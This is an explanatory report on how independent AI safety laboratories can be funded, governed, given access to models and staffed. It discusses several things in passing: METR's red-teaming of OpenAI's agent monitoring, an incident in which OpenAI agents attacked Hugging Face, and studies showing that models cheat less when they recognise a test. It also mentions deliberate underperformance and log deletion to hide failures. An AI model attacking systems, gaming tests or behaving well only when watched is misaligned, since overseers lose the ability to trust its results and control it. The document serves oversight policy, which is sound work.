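An independent board can refuse a funder's demands only if the laboratory can survive the consequences. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days.

Whoever founds a laboratory also chooses its first board, and Wallsten warns that funders have the most influence at this stage. If directors serve staggered terms and an outside body nominates their successors, that influence should fade, though slowly.

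A contract can guarantee the right to publish. When a drug company paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid medicine with cheaper versions, her contract instead let the company block publication. She finished the study in 1990 and found that the medicines worked equally well, but the results didn't appear until 1997.

An AI laboratory's right to publish needs an exception for dangerous details. The funding contract could give the funder 30 days to ask for their removal and let an outside expert settle disputes. The funder could still refuse the next grant because of an unwelcome paper, so the right to publish works best alongside long-term funding from several sources.

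### Two funders or six

Suppose three laboratories each spend $12 million a year and hold one year's spending in reserve. They differ only in how many funders they have, and each laboratory's funders give equal amounts. If each laboratory loses one funder and finds no replacement, it can use its reserve to carry on unchanged for a while.

| Number of funders | Each funder pays | Share of budget lost if one leaves | How long the reserve covers the gap |
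|---|---|---|---|
| One | $12 million | All | 1 year |
| Two | $6 million | Half | 2 years |
| Six | $2 million | One-sixth | 6 years |

A laboratory with six funders will lose a funder more often than one with two, but it is less likely to lose half its budget at once, which is usually harder to survive than several small losses. Suppose the funders give equal amounts and each independently has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one leaves is 19% with two funders and 47% with six, while the chance of losing half the budget or more is 19% with two and only about 1.6% with six.

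Real funders don't act independently. A recession could make six governments cut spending in the same year, and six donors who all made their fortunes in technology could lose money in the same crash. The reserve is also hard to build with public money, because governments often want unspent grants back.

### A well-funded institute that closed

Being part of a university does not by itself secure a laboratory's independence. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005 to study the largest threats to humanity, had considerable influence and several donors, including the foundation Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk. In 2018 it received a grant of up to £13.3 million. But the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023, and the institute closed in April 2024.

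The institute blamed administrative friction with the faculty, while some accounts also mention controversies around its director. Wallsten thinks Oxford's way of managing departments didn't suit an interdisciplinary centre with outside money and a higher profile than its host. Whichever explanation is right, having several donors couldn't save the institute when its host controlled its fundraising and contracts. Wallsten therefore recommends a separate legal body with its own board, which can work with universities without belonging to one.

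A laboratory funded by philanthropy faces a different risk if most of its money comes from one foundation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies AI and national security, had received more than $100 million by 2025, mostly from Open Philanthropy. Wallsten considers this dependence as dangerous as dependence on a government, even if the foundation means well, because a change in the foundation's priorities could close the centre.

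Donors can have commercial interests too. Jaan Tallinn, one of LawZero's first backers, was also an early investor in Anthropic. That doesn't make his gift improper, but a laboratory that tests Anthropic's models should disclose such a link just as it would disclose money from the company.

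## How can an outside laboratory get access to the models it tests?

METR needs AI companies' permission for most of its testing. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with developers. The other three, which it wrote without any company's involvement, cover DeepSeek and Qwen, which are open Chinese models.

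A laboratory can examine a closed model earlier or in more depth than an ordinary customer only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to cooperate.

### What each kind of access can answer

An ordinary user account is enough to find out whether a product gives harmful help today. For example, a laboratory can ask a chatbot to write a scam email. But it can only do this after the product is released, and the developer can change the model or close the account during the test.

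With early black-box access, the laboratory queries the model before release, while the developer can still fix it or hold it back. But refusals can still hide what the model is able to do. If a model refuses 98 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus and answers the other two well, the laboratory can't tell whether those two answers were luck or the model could have answered all 100.

An outside laboratory could test a version of the model without safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only" because they have trained it to comply with almost any request. Customers never use this version, but its answers show what somebody could get by breaking the ordinary version's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried. Comparing the two versions also shows how much protection the safeguards add.

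Reasoning records, also called the chain of thought, are the notes a model writes as it works. They help explain why it did something. If an AI agent deletes a log file, for example, the notes may show whether it was saving space or hiding a failed attempt. Developers often show customers only a summary of these notes, so a laboratory needs access to the raw version. Even the raw notes aren't conclusive, because they can leave out what drove the model's behaviour.

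White-box access can help researchers find what the notes leave out. They can retrain a copy of the model to see whether it is more capable than a low score suggests, or search its internal activity for patterns that accompany false answers. These are among the best ways to detect a model that deliberately underperforms, although they are new and can give misleading results.

Finally, a developer can give outsiders access to its internal systems and let them read code and documents and question staff. This helps them judge whether the company would notice if one of its own AI agents misbehaved, which they couldn't learn by querying the model.

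| Kind of access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Will this product help a scammer today? | What the developer could have fixed before release |
| Early black-box queries | Would it help a scammer if released next month? | What the model knows but refuses to say |
| Model without safeguards | How much could it help someone who broke the safeguards? | Why it behaves as it does |
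| Raw reasoning records | Did it cheat on purpose or make a mistake? | Reasons missing from the notes |
| White-box access | Is it hiding a skill? | How the company uses and watches it |
| Company's internal systems | Would anybody notice a misbehaving agent? | How the model behaves elsewhere |

A laboratory may have extensive access of one kind and none of another, as METR found twice at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

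### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, studied the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They had access to the company's code, its internal documents and the instructions given to the monitor, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff, and METR published a shorter account on 22 October.

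*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) describes an exercise in which OpenAI controlled the setting. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site. The exercise covered the system as it stood on 21 July and excluded changes already under way.

OpenAI responded that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) notes that METR hadn't evaluated the fixes. A week after METR's report, OpenAI published a description of its monitoring, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), but this can't replace a second visit. Future agreements should include one, because otherwise the public has only the company's word that a problem found by an outsider has been fixed.

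Anthropic had allowed a similar exercise earlier in the year. METR (2026) describes how David Rein, who later went to OpenAI, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. He had substantial access to internal systems, and staff were available to answer questions. An Anthropic employee had initiated the collaboration, so this kind of access can depend on someone inside the company wanting it, as well as on company policy.

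### Six days after an attack

METR's other visit to OpenAI concerned an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, including one it had asked METR to add. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

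METR's investigators first had two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit, they had a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first and was chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. Wijk and colleagues say the extra data and time substantially changed their understanding of the attack. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, METR would have published a weaker report and might not have known what it had missed.

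Even with all this data, the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, neither of which the investigators could do for the main model at OpenAI.

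They also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). If the average transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. They found that it made errors in its analysis and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They noticed no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out. An outside laboratory would do better to use its own model or one from another developer, though the company would then have to let that model read confidential material.

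### Who can change the report?

METR accepted no payment for this work, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public report to 30. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone.

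METR had more freedom when it prepared its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal model with its raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and could withdraw without METR revealing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't know whether another company withdrew because it didn't like its results.

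| METR's work | What the company could do to the public report |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information |
| Study of four companies, early 2026 | Remove its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving any |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Remove non-public information, apart from scope and terms |
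| Study of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Remove details of an exploit |

A company's right to check a report for secrets can also delay publication, since the laboratory must wait for the company's answer. METR published its account of the study of OpenAI's monitoring 72 days after the study ended. Some of that time would have gone on writing and on letting OpenAI fix problems, so the gap isn't evidence of obstruction. A fixed deadline for the company's comments would make obstruction easier to spot.

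METR's reports on the four companies and on Hugging Face open with a statement on whether the companies removed anything important to the conclusions without an explicit note in the text. This is a good safeguard that other laboratories could copy. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but a company can't secretly remove the main finding unless METR cooperates.

### Does goodwill soften the findings?

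METR has admitted that its reliance on strong relationships with AI companies affects what it reports. In the study of four companies, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but outsiders can't check whether METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company. The decision to avoid comparisons is harder to defend. A government choosing which company's AI to use in its hospitals would want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents best, and METR was unusually well placed to help.

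Wijk and colleagues similarly admit that, when writing about Hugging Face, they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This worry affected their decisions on drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their main conclusions, as METR does for the four-company study.

This is evidence of softer wording and missing details, but it doesn't show that METR has reversed a conclusion to please a company. METR has published flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, which counts against that suspicion. It also deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. Its admissions don't show that it is more compromised than its peers, because a less candid evaluator might have softened its findings more without disclosing it.

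Money would not remove this pressure. METR's *Updates* report around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably afford to lose its free credits. Access to a model that only one company has would be much harder to replace.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

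Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

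The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information it says the researchers mishandled, and a company can have good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with an approved evaluator. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. An engineer who doesn't know what information Korbak was accused of mishandling may answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible, or ask a lawyer to sit in. The researchers said they feared that what the company had said about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

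An access agreement could reduce this risk by stating which employees may speak to the evaluators, what they may share and who decides when an employee is unsure. Employees could then rely on a written rule, and the company would find it harder to punish them for a conversation it had allowed.

### Agreements with governments

Government institutes also rely mostly on companies' goodwill. The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits and has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum normally records the two sides' intentions, and neither can sue if the other stops cooperating. In September, Britain went 17 days without new American models, which showed that this kind of arrangement guarantees little.

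The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that provided for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were also voluntary, and it is unclear from their public descriptions how far a company can withhold a finding.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal power to demand access to models. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, if the documents the European Commission has requested aren't enough to show whether a developer is obeying the law, the Commission can evaluate the developer's general-purpose AI model itself. It can also investigate risks from the most powerful models, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including access to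 the source code.

This power took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

An outside laboratory can use Article 92 only if the Commission opens an evaluation and appoints the laboratory's staff, who must be independent of AI developers. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that would run such an evaluation, already has a contract with METR for advice on the risks of losing control of AI. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. The power is only four months old, so there is little experience to judge it by.

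The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, and developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models. There are exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. In ordinary times, the code is more useful to a laboratory than Article 92 because it doesn't depend on the Commission opening a case.

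No US federal statute gives outside laboratories a right to test models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but can meet this requirement by disclosing that they used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

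SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so it might not protect someone in Korbak's position.

### The case for a legal right

A legal right of access would stop a company from withdrawing from testing when it expected a bad result. It would also let a laboratory compare companies or publish an unflattering finding without fear of losing access to the next model. Developers have three serious objections, but each is a better reason to design the law carefully than to reject it.

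AI companies worry first about trade secrets. Raw reasoning and training data could help a competitor copy a model, and OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited what METR could quote. But a laboratory can examine secret material without publishing it. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and using code names for unreleased models, which only the researchers working on them may discuss. The case for withholding secrets is much stronger when a laboratory builds its own AI, as LawZero does, and a law could reasonably exclude such laboratories from the most sensitive material.

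Security is a stronger objection, because every outside copy of a model gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A legal right of access should therefore not usually require a company to hand over its weights. The researchers can go to the company instead, as they did at OpenAI. But the company may then be able to see what they search for, so they should bring their own equipment for notes and keep some test questions secret until the last moment.

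Delay matters most when a laboratory must finish testing a model before its release. The company might lose customers while it waits, and users might have to keep an older, less safe model. The law could give evaluators a fixed period, such as 30 days, after which the company could release the model unless a regulator objected. The laboratory could start testing an unfinished version earlier, then spend the 30 days checking what had changed. Delay is a weak objection to outside investigations of incidents and internal systems, because the company can keep working during them.

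The best argument for voluntary access is that companies may show more to evaluators they have invited. OpenAI gave METR extra data and raised METR's rate limit on its models from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Under a legal duty, OpenAI's lawyers might have supplied only what the statute listed. A law would work best if it set a minimum that companies could exceed and gave evaluators the power to ask for more data when the first batch proves inadequate.

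Smaller countries would find such a law hard to enforce alone. Canada could require access to models sold to Canadians, but a developer might leave the Canadian market rather than comply. Leaving the EU market would be much harder, so Canada would probably gain more by joining European evaluations than by writing its own version of Article 92.

### When the model recognises the test

Even complete access can produce misleading results if a model behaves differently in tests. Developers report signs of test recognition in system cards, which they publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

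A model may behave well only when it detects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that supports this concern. When given a task that it could complete by cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

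If those rates held in real use, a tester who saw 7% would expect 70 cases of cheating in 1,000 jobs, but there would be 340. peralice calls the work tentative. The comparison used only one task and a very obvious cue that a competent tester would avoid.

By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and telling it something false about the purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

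The two findings may be compatible. peralice's extra line mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark, so it may have revealed the test's purpose. If so, a laboratory should be more concerned about a model guessing what a test measures than about it recognising that it is being tested. The laboratory could run the same task with several apparent purposes and see how much the answers change. If they change a lot, it should be wary of relying on any single score.

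With more access, a laboratory may see in a model's raw reasoning that it has guessed a test's purpose, or use white-box methods to detect recognition that the reasoning doesn't mention. But the most direct check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and the developer holds the records of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. An outside laboratory can run its own fixed tests and try to provoke a model with fairly ordinary access, but it can't monitor how a company's customers use it.

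Those records contain customers' private conversations and business data, so a developer can't simply hand them over. It could instead run the laboratory's analysis on its own computers and return only the totals. The laboratory would then need to confirm that the developer had used all the relevant records, for example by choosing a random sample for a few of its own researchers to inspect on site.

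## Who would work there, and what would staff and computing cost?

Access to a company's code or a model's weights is useful only to people who understand them, and most of those people work for AI companies. An outside laboratory has to hire some of them away, or train others and then keep them. It also needs a lot of computing, which can cost more than the staff.

### Pay

Job notices from 2026 give a rough idea of the pay a laboratory has to compete with. The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team*; *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) from The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; a research vacancy at METR; and The AI Market Pulse, a website that averaged the pay in 104 notices for research engineers. Currency conversions use the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which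 valued £120 million at $161 million in October.

| Employer | Advertised yearly pay | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | £45,505–£51,241 | $61,000–$69,000 |
| AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | $87,000–$195,000 |
| METR | $250,000–$450,000 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| Average of 104 notices | $229,000–$392,000 | $229,000–$392,000 |

METR's lowest salary is higher than the AI Security Institute's highest. The British institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. At the top grade, base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" makes up the rest, so the contribution is about £21,600, or 15% of total pay. Even with the pension, the best package is worth about $224,000. The institute still pays well for the British public sector, since staff in its lowest grade earn more than the Turing's AI security engineer.

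METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. That looks true of many jobs, though The AI Market Pulse lists jobs at Anthropic paying $850,000, a large figure for which one website's reading of job notices is weak evidence. Salaries also understate what frontier developers offer, because their staff usually receive shares as well, which a non-profit cannot give.

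A public laboratory cannot match what companies pay the most sought-after researchers. Epoch AI, a research group, roughly estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a few top researchers. A company can rationally pay that much because it spends so much on computing. If a top researcher's judgement makes a $5 billion research programme 1% more efficient, the company saves $50 million, whereas the same improvement to a laboratory's $100 million programme saves $1 million. A public laboratory should therefore not compete for these few people, and should try to hire very good researchers who want something other than the highest salary.

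### What else a laboratory can offer

The AI Security Institute promises in its job notice that staff will work on models before their release, have chances to publish, be free from product pressure and have direct contact with the prime minister's office. It also offers at least 25 days of leave and five days a year for learning. The biggest attraction may be access to several companies' models, since an Anthropic researcher mostly studies Anthropic's.

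These attractions have helped the institute hire more than 100 technical staff, but its leaders have changed often. By November 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page described Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung had also stepped back, for personal reasons. There is no public evidence that Irving or Gal left because of pay. The page listed no open technical roles, a month after the Treasury promised the institute £120 million, though the institute may have been between rounds of hiring.

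The American institute has had more trouble. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, leaving it without a permanent head, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason.

Short stays are expensive even when staff leave on good terms. A laboratory with 200 researchers must replace 100 a year if they stay for two years on average, but only 50 if they stay for four. New staff also take time to learn how each company works, and the companies' engineers have to explain it again.

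### Testing a former employer

Many people who lead public work on AI safety used to work for the companies they now assess. Leung led OpenAI's governance team, and Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. People also move the other way, as Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, did when she joined Anthropic in 2025.

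People who have trained frontier models bring knowledge that a laboratory would struggle to get elsewhere. They know which checks a team tends to rush before a launch, and which internal records would show that it had rushed them. An outsider may not know that those records exist, and so won't ask for them.

They may also give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt, or hope to go back. Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose a scientist on the British institute's top salary still owns $2 million of stock in a former employer. A critical report that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the scientist $200,000, slightly more than a year's pay.

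Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it leaves readers unsure how much to discount a finding. Limits on shareholdings are more effective. The US Food and Drug Administration bars many of its employees, along with their spouses and young children, from owning shares in the companies it regulates most closely. An AI laboratory should copy this rule, because it would lose little expertise by doing so. Until recently, former employees of frontier developers often found their shares hard to sell, because the companies were private. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November should make selling easier for its former staff, once any restrictions on early sales end.

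Recusal, or staying out of a case, is more disruptive. American federal employees, including the American institute's staff, normally have to stay out of cases involving a company they worked for in the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. They also commit a crime if they work on a case that affects a company they are negotiating a job with. Recusal works well in a large agency, where a colleague can take over. But if three of a laboratory's four experts on biological weapons came from OpenAI last year, recusal would leave one person to test OpenAI's next model. Pairing a former employee with a colleague who has no such link, and giving the colleague the final say, would let the laboratory use more of its experts' knowledge.

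Waiting periods address the risk that staff will favour companies they hope to return to. For two years after leaving, European Union officials, including those of the European AI Office, must tell their institution about a new job, and it can forbid the move or attach conditions if the job conflicts with its interests. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The accounting rule is clever because it places the burden on the company and the firm, so nobody has to stop an individual from changing jobs.

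A non-profit can't always impose a waiting period by contract. California, where METR is based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. In Germany, where LawZero plans an office, such agreements are legal for up to two years, but the employer must pay the person at least half their former earnings during that time. If 20 researchers left a laboratory each year and it paid each of them half of a $350,000 salary for a year, the total would be $3.5 million, a reasonable price for removing much of the temptation. The waiting period might also put off applicants, since a year away from frontier research is a long time in AI.

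### Computing for three different jobs

Testing existing models takes much less computing than training a guardrail, and training a frontier model takes far more than either. The testing estimate in this table assumes 200 tasks, ten attempts at each, and five million tokens per attempt, at $5 per million tokens.

The training estimates follow a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of data. They assume that a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2.50 an hour. Newer chips may do the same work for less.

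| Job | Example | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test an existing model | 2,000 attempts in all | $50,000 |
| Adapt an open model as a guardrail | 70 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | $7,000 per run |
| Train a guardrail from scratch | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $11 million per run |
| Train a frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | $174 million for the final run |

Testing can cost several times more when the work is unusual. For example, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of model access. A laboratory that examined 12 models a year, at $50,000 to $400,000 each, would spend about $600,000 to $5 million on testing, which many philanthropic funders could afford.

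The cost range for guardrails is much wider. One hundred trial runs of the small version would cost about $700,000, while ten runs from scratch would cost about $110 million. LawZero planned to start with open models, which is sensible for early experiments. But those models were trained to imitate people, which LawZero wants to avoid, so it may eventually have to train a model from scratch.

California's SB 53 starts to apply to frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. Some models have cost more than a training run of that size, and a rough outside estimate for the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is $400 million. OpenAI appears to have used most of its computing in 2024 on experiments, some of which would have failed, so a laboratory training a frontier model would need to budget for experiments as well as the final run.

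### $2,400 a day

Researchers now use a lot of computing just to do their own jobs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If 200 researchers at a public laboratory did the same for 230 working days, the yearly bill would be:

200 × 230 × $2,400 = $110.4 million

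That is $552,000 per researcher, more than the top of METR's advertised salary range. LawZero wants more than 200 staff, though not all of them will be researchers. The C$300 million from Canada and Germany is worth about $214 million, at about C$1.40 to the US dollar. That would pay this bill for less than two years and leave nothing for salaries.

This table adds $70 million a year for salaries, assuming 200 researchers paid at the middle of METR's range. It leaves out offices, support staff and the cost of training any models.

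| AI use per researcher | Yearly AI bill | With salaries | How long $214 million would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 a day | $110 million | $180 million | 1.2 years |
| $2,400 a day, with a 40% discount | $66 million | $136 million | 1.6 years |
| $600 a day | $28 million | $98 million | 2.2 years |
| $9,600 a day | $442 million | $512 million | 5 months |

The $600 figure is close to what the median OpenAI researcher used in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). Use therefore roughly quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Two more doublings would take it to $9,600. Growth that fast can't last long, but a laboratory that set a five-year computing budget today would probably get it badly wrong.

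Multiplying by the median may also underestimate the bill, because a few heavy users can raise the average above the median. If 180 researchers each used $2,400 of computing a day and 20 each used $12,000, the bill would be about $155 million.

A laboratory may not need to copy OpenAI, though. OpenAI's researchers can use its models at cost, so they have less reason to economise than people who pay list prices. The Rundown AI reports that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. OpenAI's researchers still complained about poor research judgement and "AI slop". An evaluator that used agents mainly to write code and sort transcripts could probably get much of the benefit for $600 a day.

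But using too little AI could leave the laboratory behind. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If agents are worth even half that much, a laboratory with fewer people and more computing might do better work than the 200-person one in the table. Governments tend to find it difficult to choose computing over staff because ministers like to announce new jobs.

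Donated computing could cover much of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab credits worth up to £200 million, or about $268 million. That much would cover the $110 million annual bill for more than two years. But an evaluator that accepted such a gift would rely on the companies it tests for its everyday tools. Paying full price doesn't fully solve the problem, because the laboratory would then send developers $110 million of public money a year and might let them see its work as it passed through their models.

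Publicly owned computing is better for sensitive work. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in Britain's public research and supercomputing programmes. Its staff can run open models there without asking a developer. Open models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, but a laboratory could use them to plan its tests and keep the closed models for work that reveals nothing sensitive.

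### Guarding secrets

An evaluator that only queries models over the internet doesn't hold their weights, but it still has to protect its findings, such as a working jailbreak or a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a virus. A laboratory that trains a powerful model also has to guard the weights against thieves who may work for a foreign government.

Staff are a large part of the cost. Keeping one security desk occupied at all times takes 8,760 hours a year. A person working 230 eight-hour days covers 1,840 hours, so each desk needs about five people. Two desks and ten engineers to secure the computers would require about 20 people, who would cost $5 million a year at an average of $250,000 each. Separate computers for dangerous work and regular attempts by outsiders to break in could easily double that. Even $10 million is small compared with the AI bill, and trying to save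 on security would be foolish. Stopping the most capable governments from breaking in would cost far more, and nobody has shown that an organisation can do it while its researchers work at a normal pace.

Vetting costs less but rules out many good candidates. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and basic clearance, and the Control Red Team strongly prefers people who can pass a counter-terrorism check. According to the institute's *Careers* page, that check and the next level up usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A Canadian who had just moved to London could therefore start work on most tests but might wait ten years to see the most secret evidence.

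Low pay makes this shortage worse. The Alan Turing Institute advertised a two-year post this summer that required eligibility for the highest level of vetting and paid £45,505 to £51,465. Few people with both the skills and ten years in the country would take it.

An international laboratory would face the same problem in every member country, because each one does its own vetting. A German clearance doesn't automatically let its holder read Canadian secrets, so LawZero's Berlin staff might be unable to see work that their colleagues in Montreal did with Canada's security agencies. The practical solution is to limit the amount of classified work. A laboratory with 200 researchers might clear 20 of them for work on weapons and let the rest publish, which would keep most of its jobs open to foreigners. Few colleagues could check the work of those 20, so the laboratory would also need cleared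 reviewers from outside.
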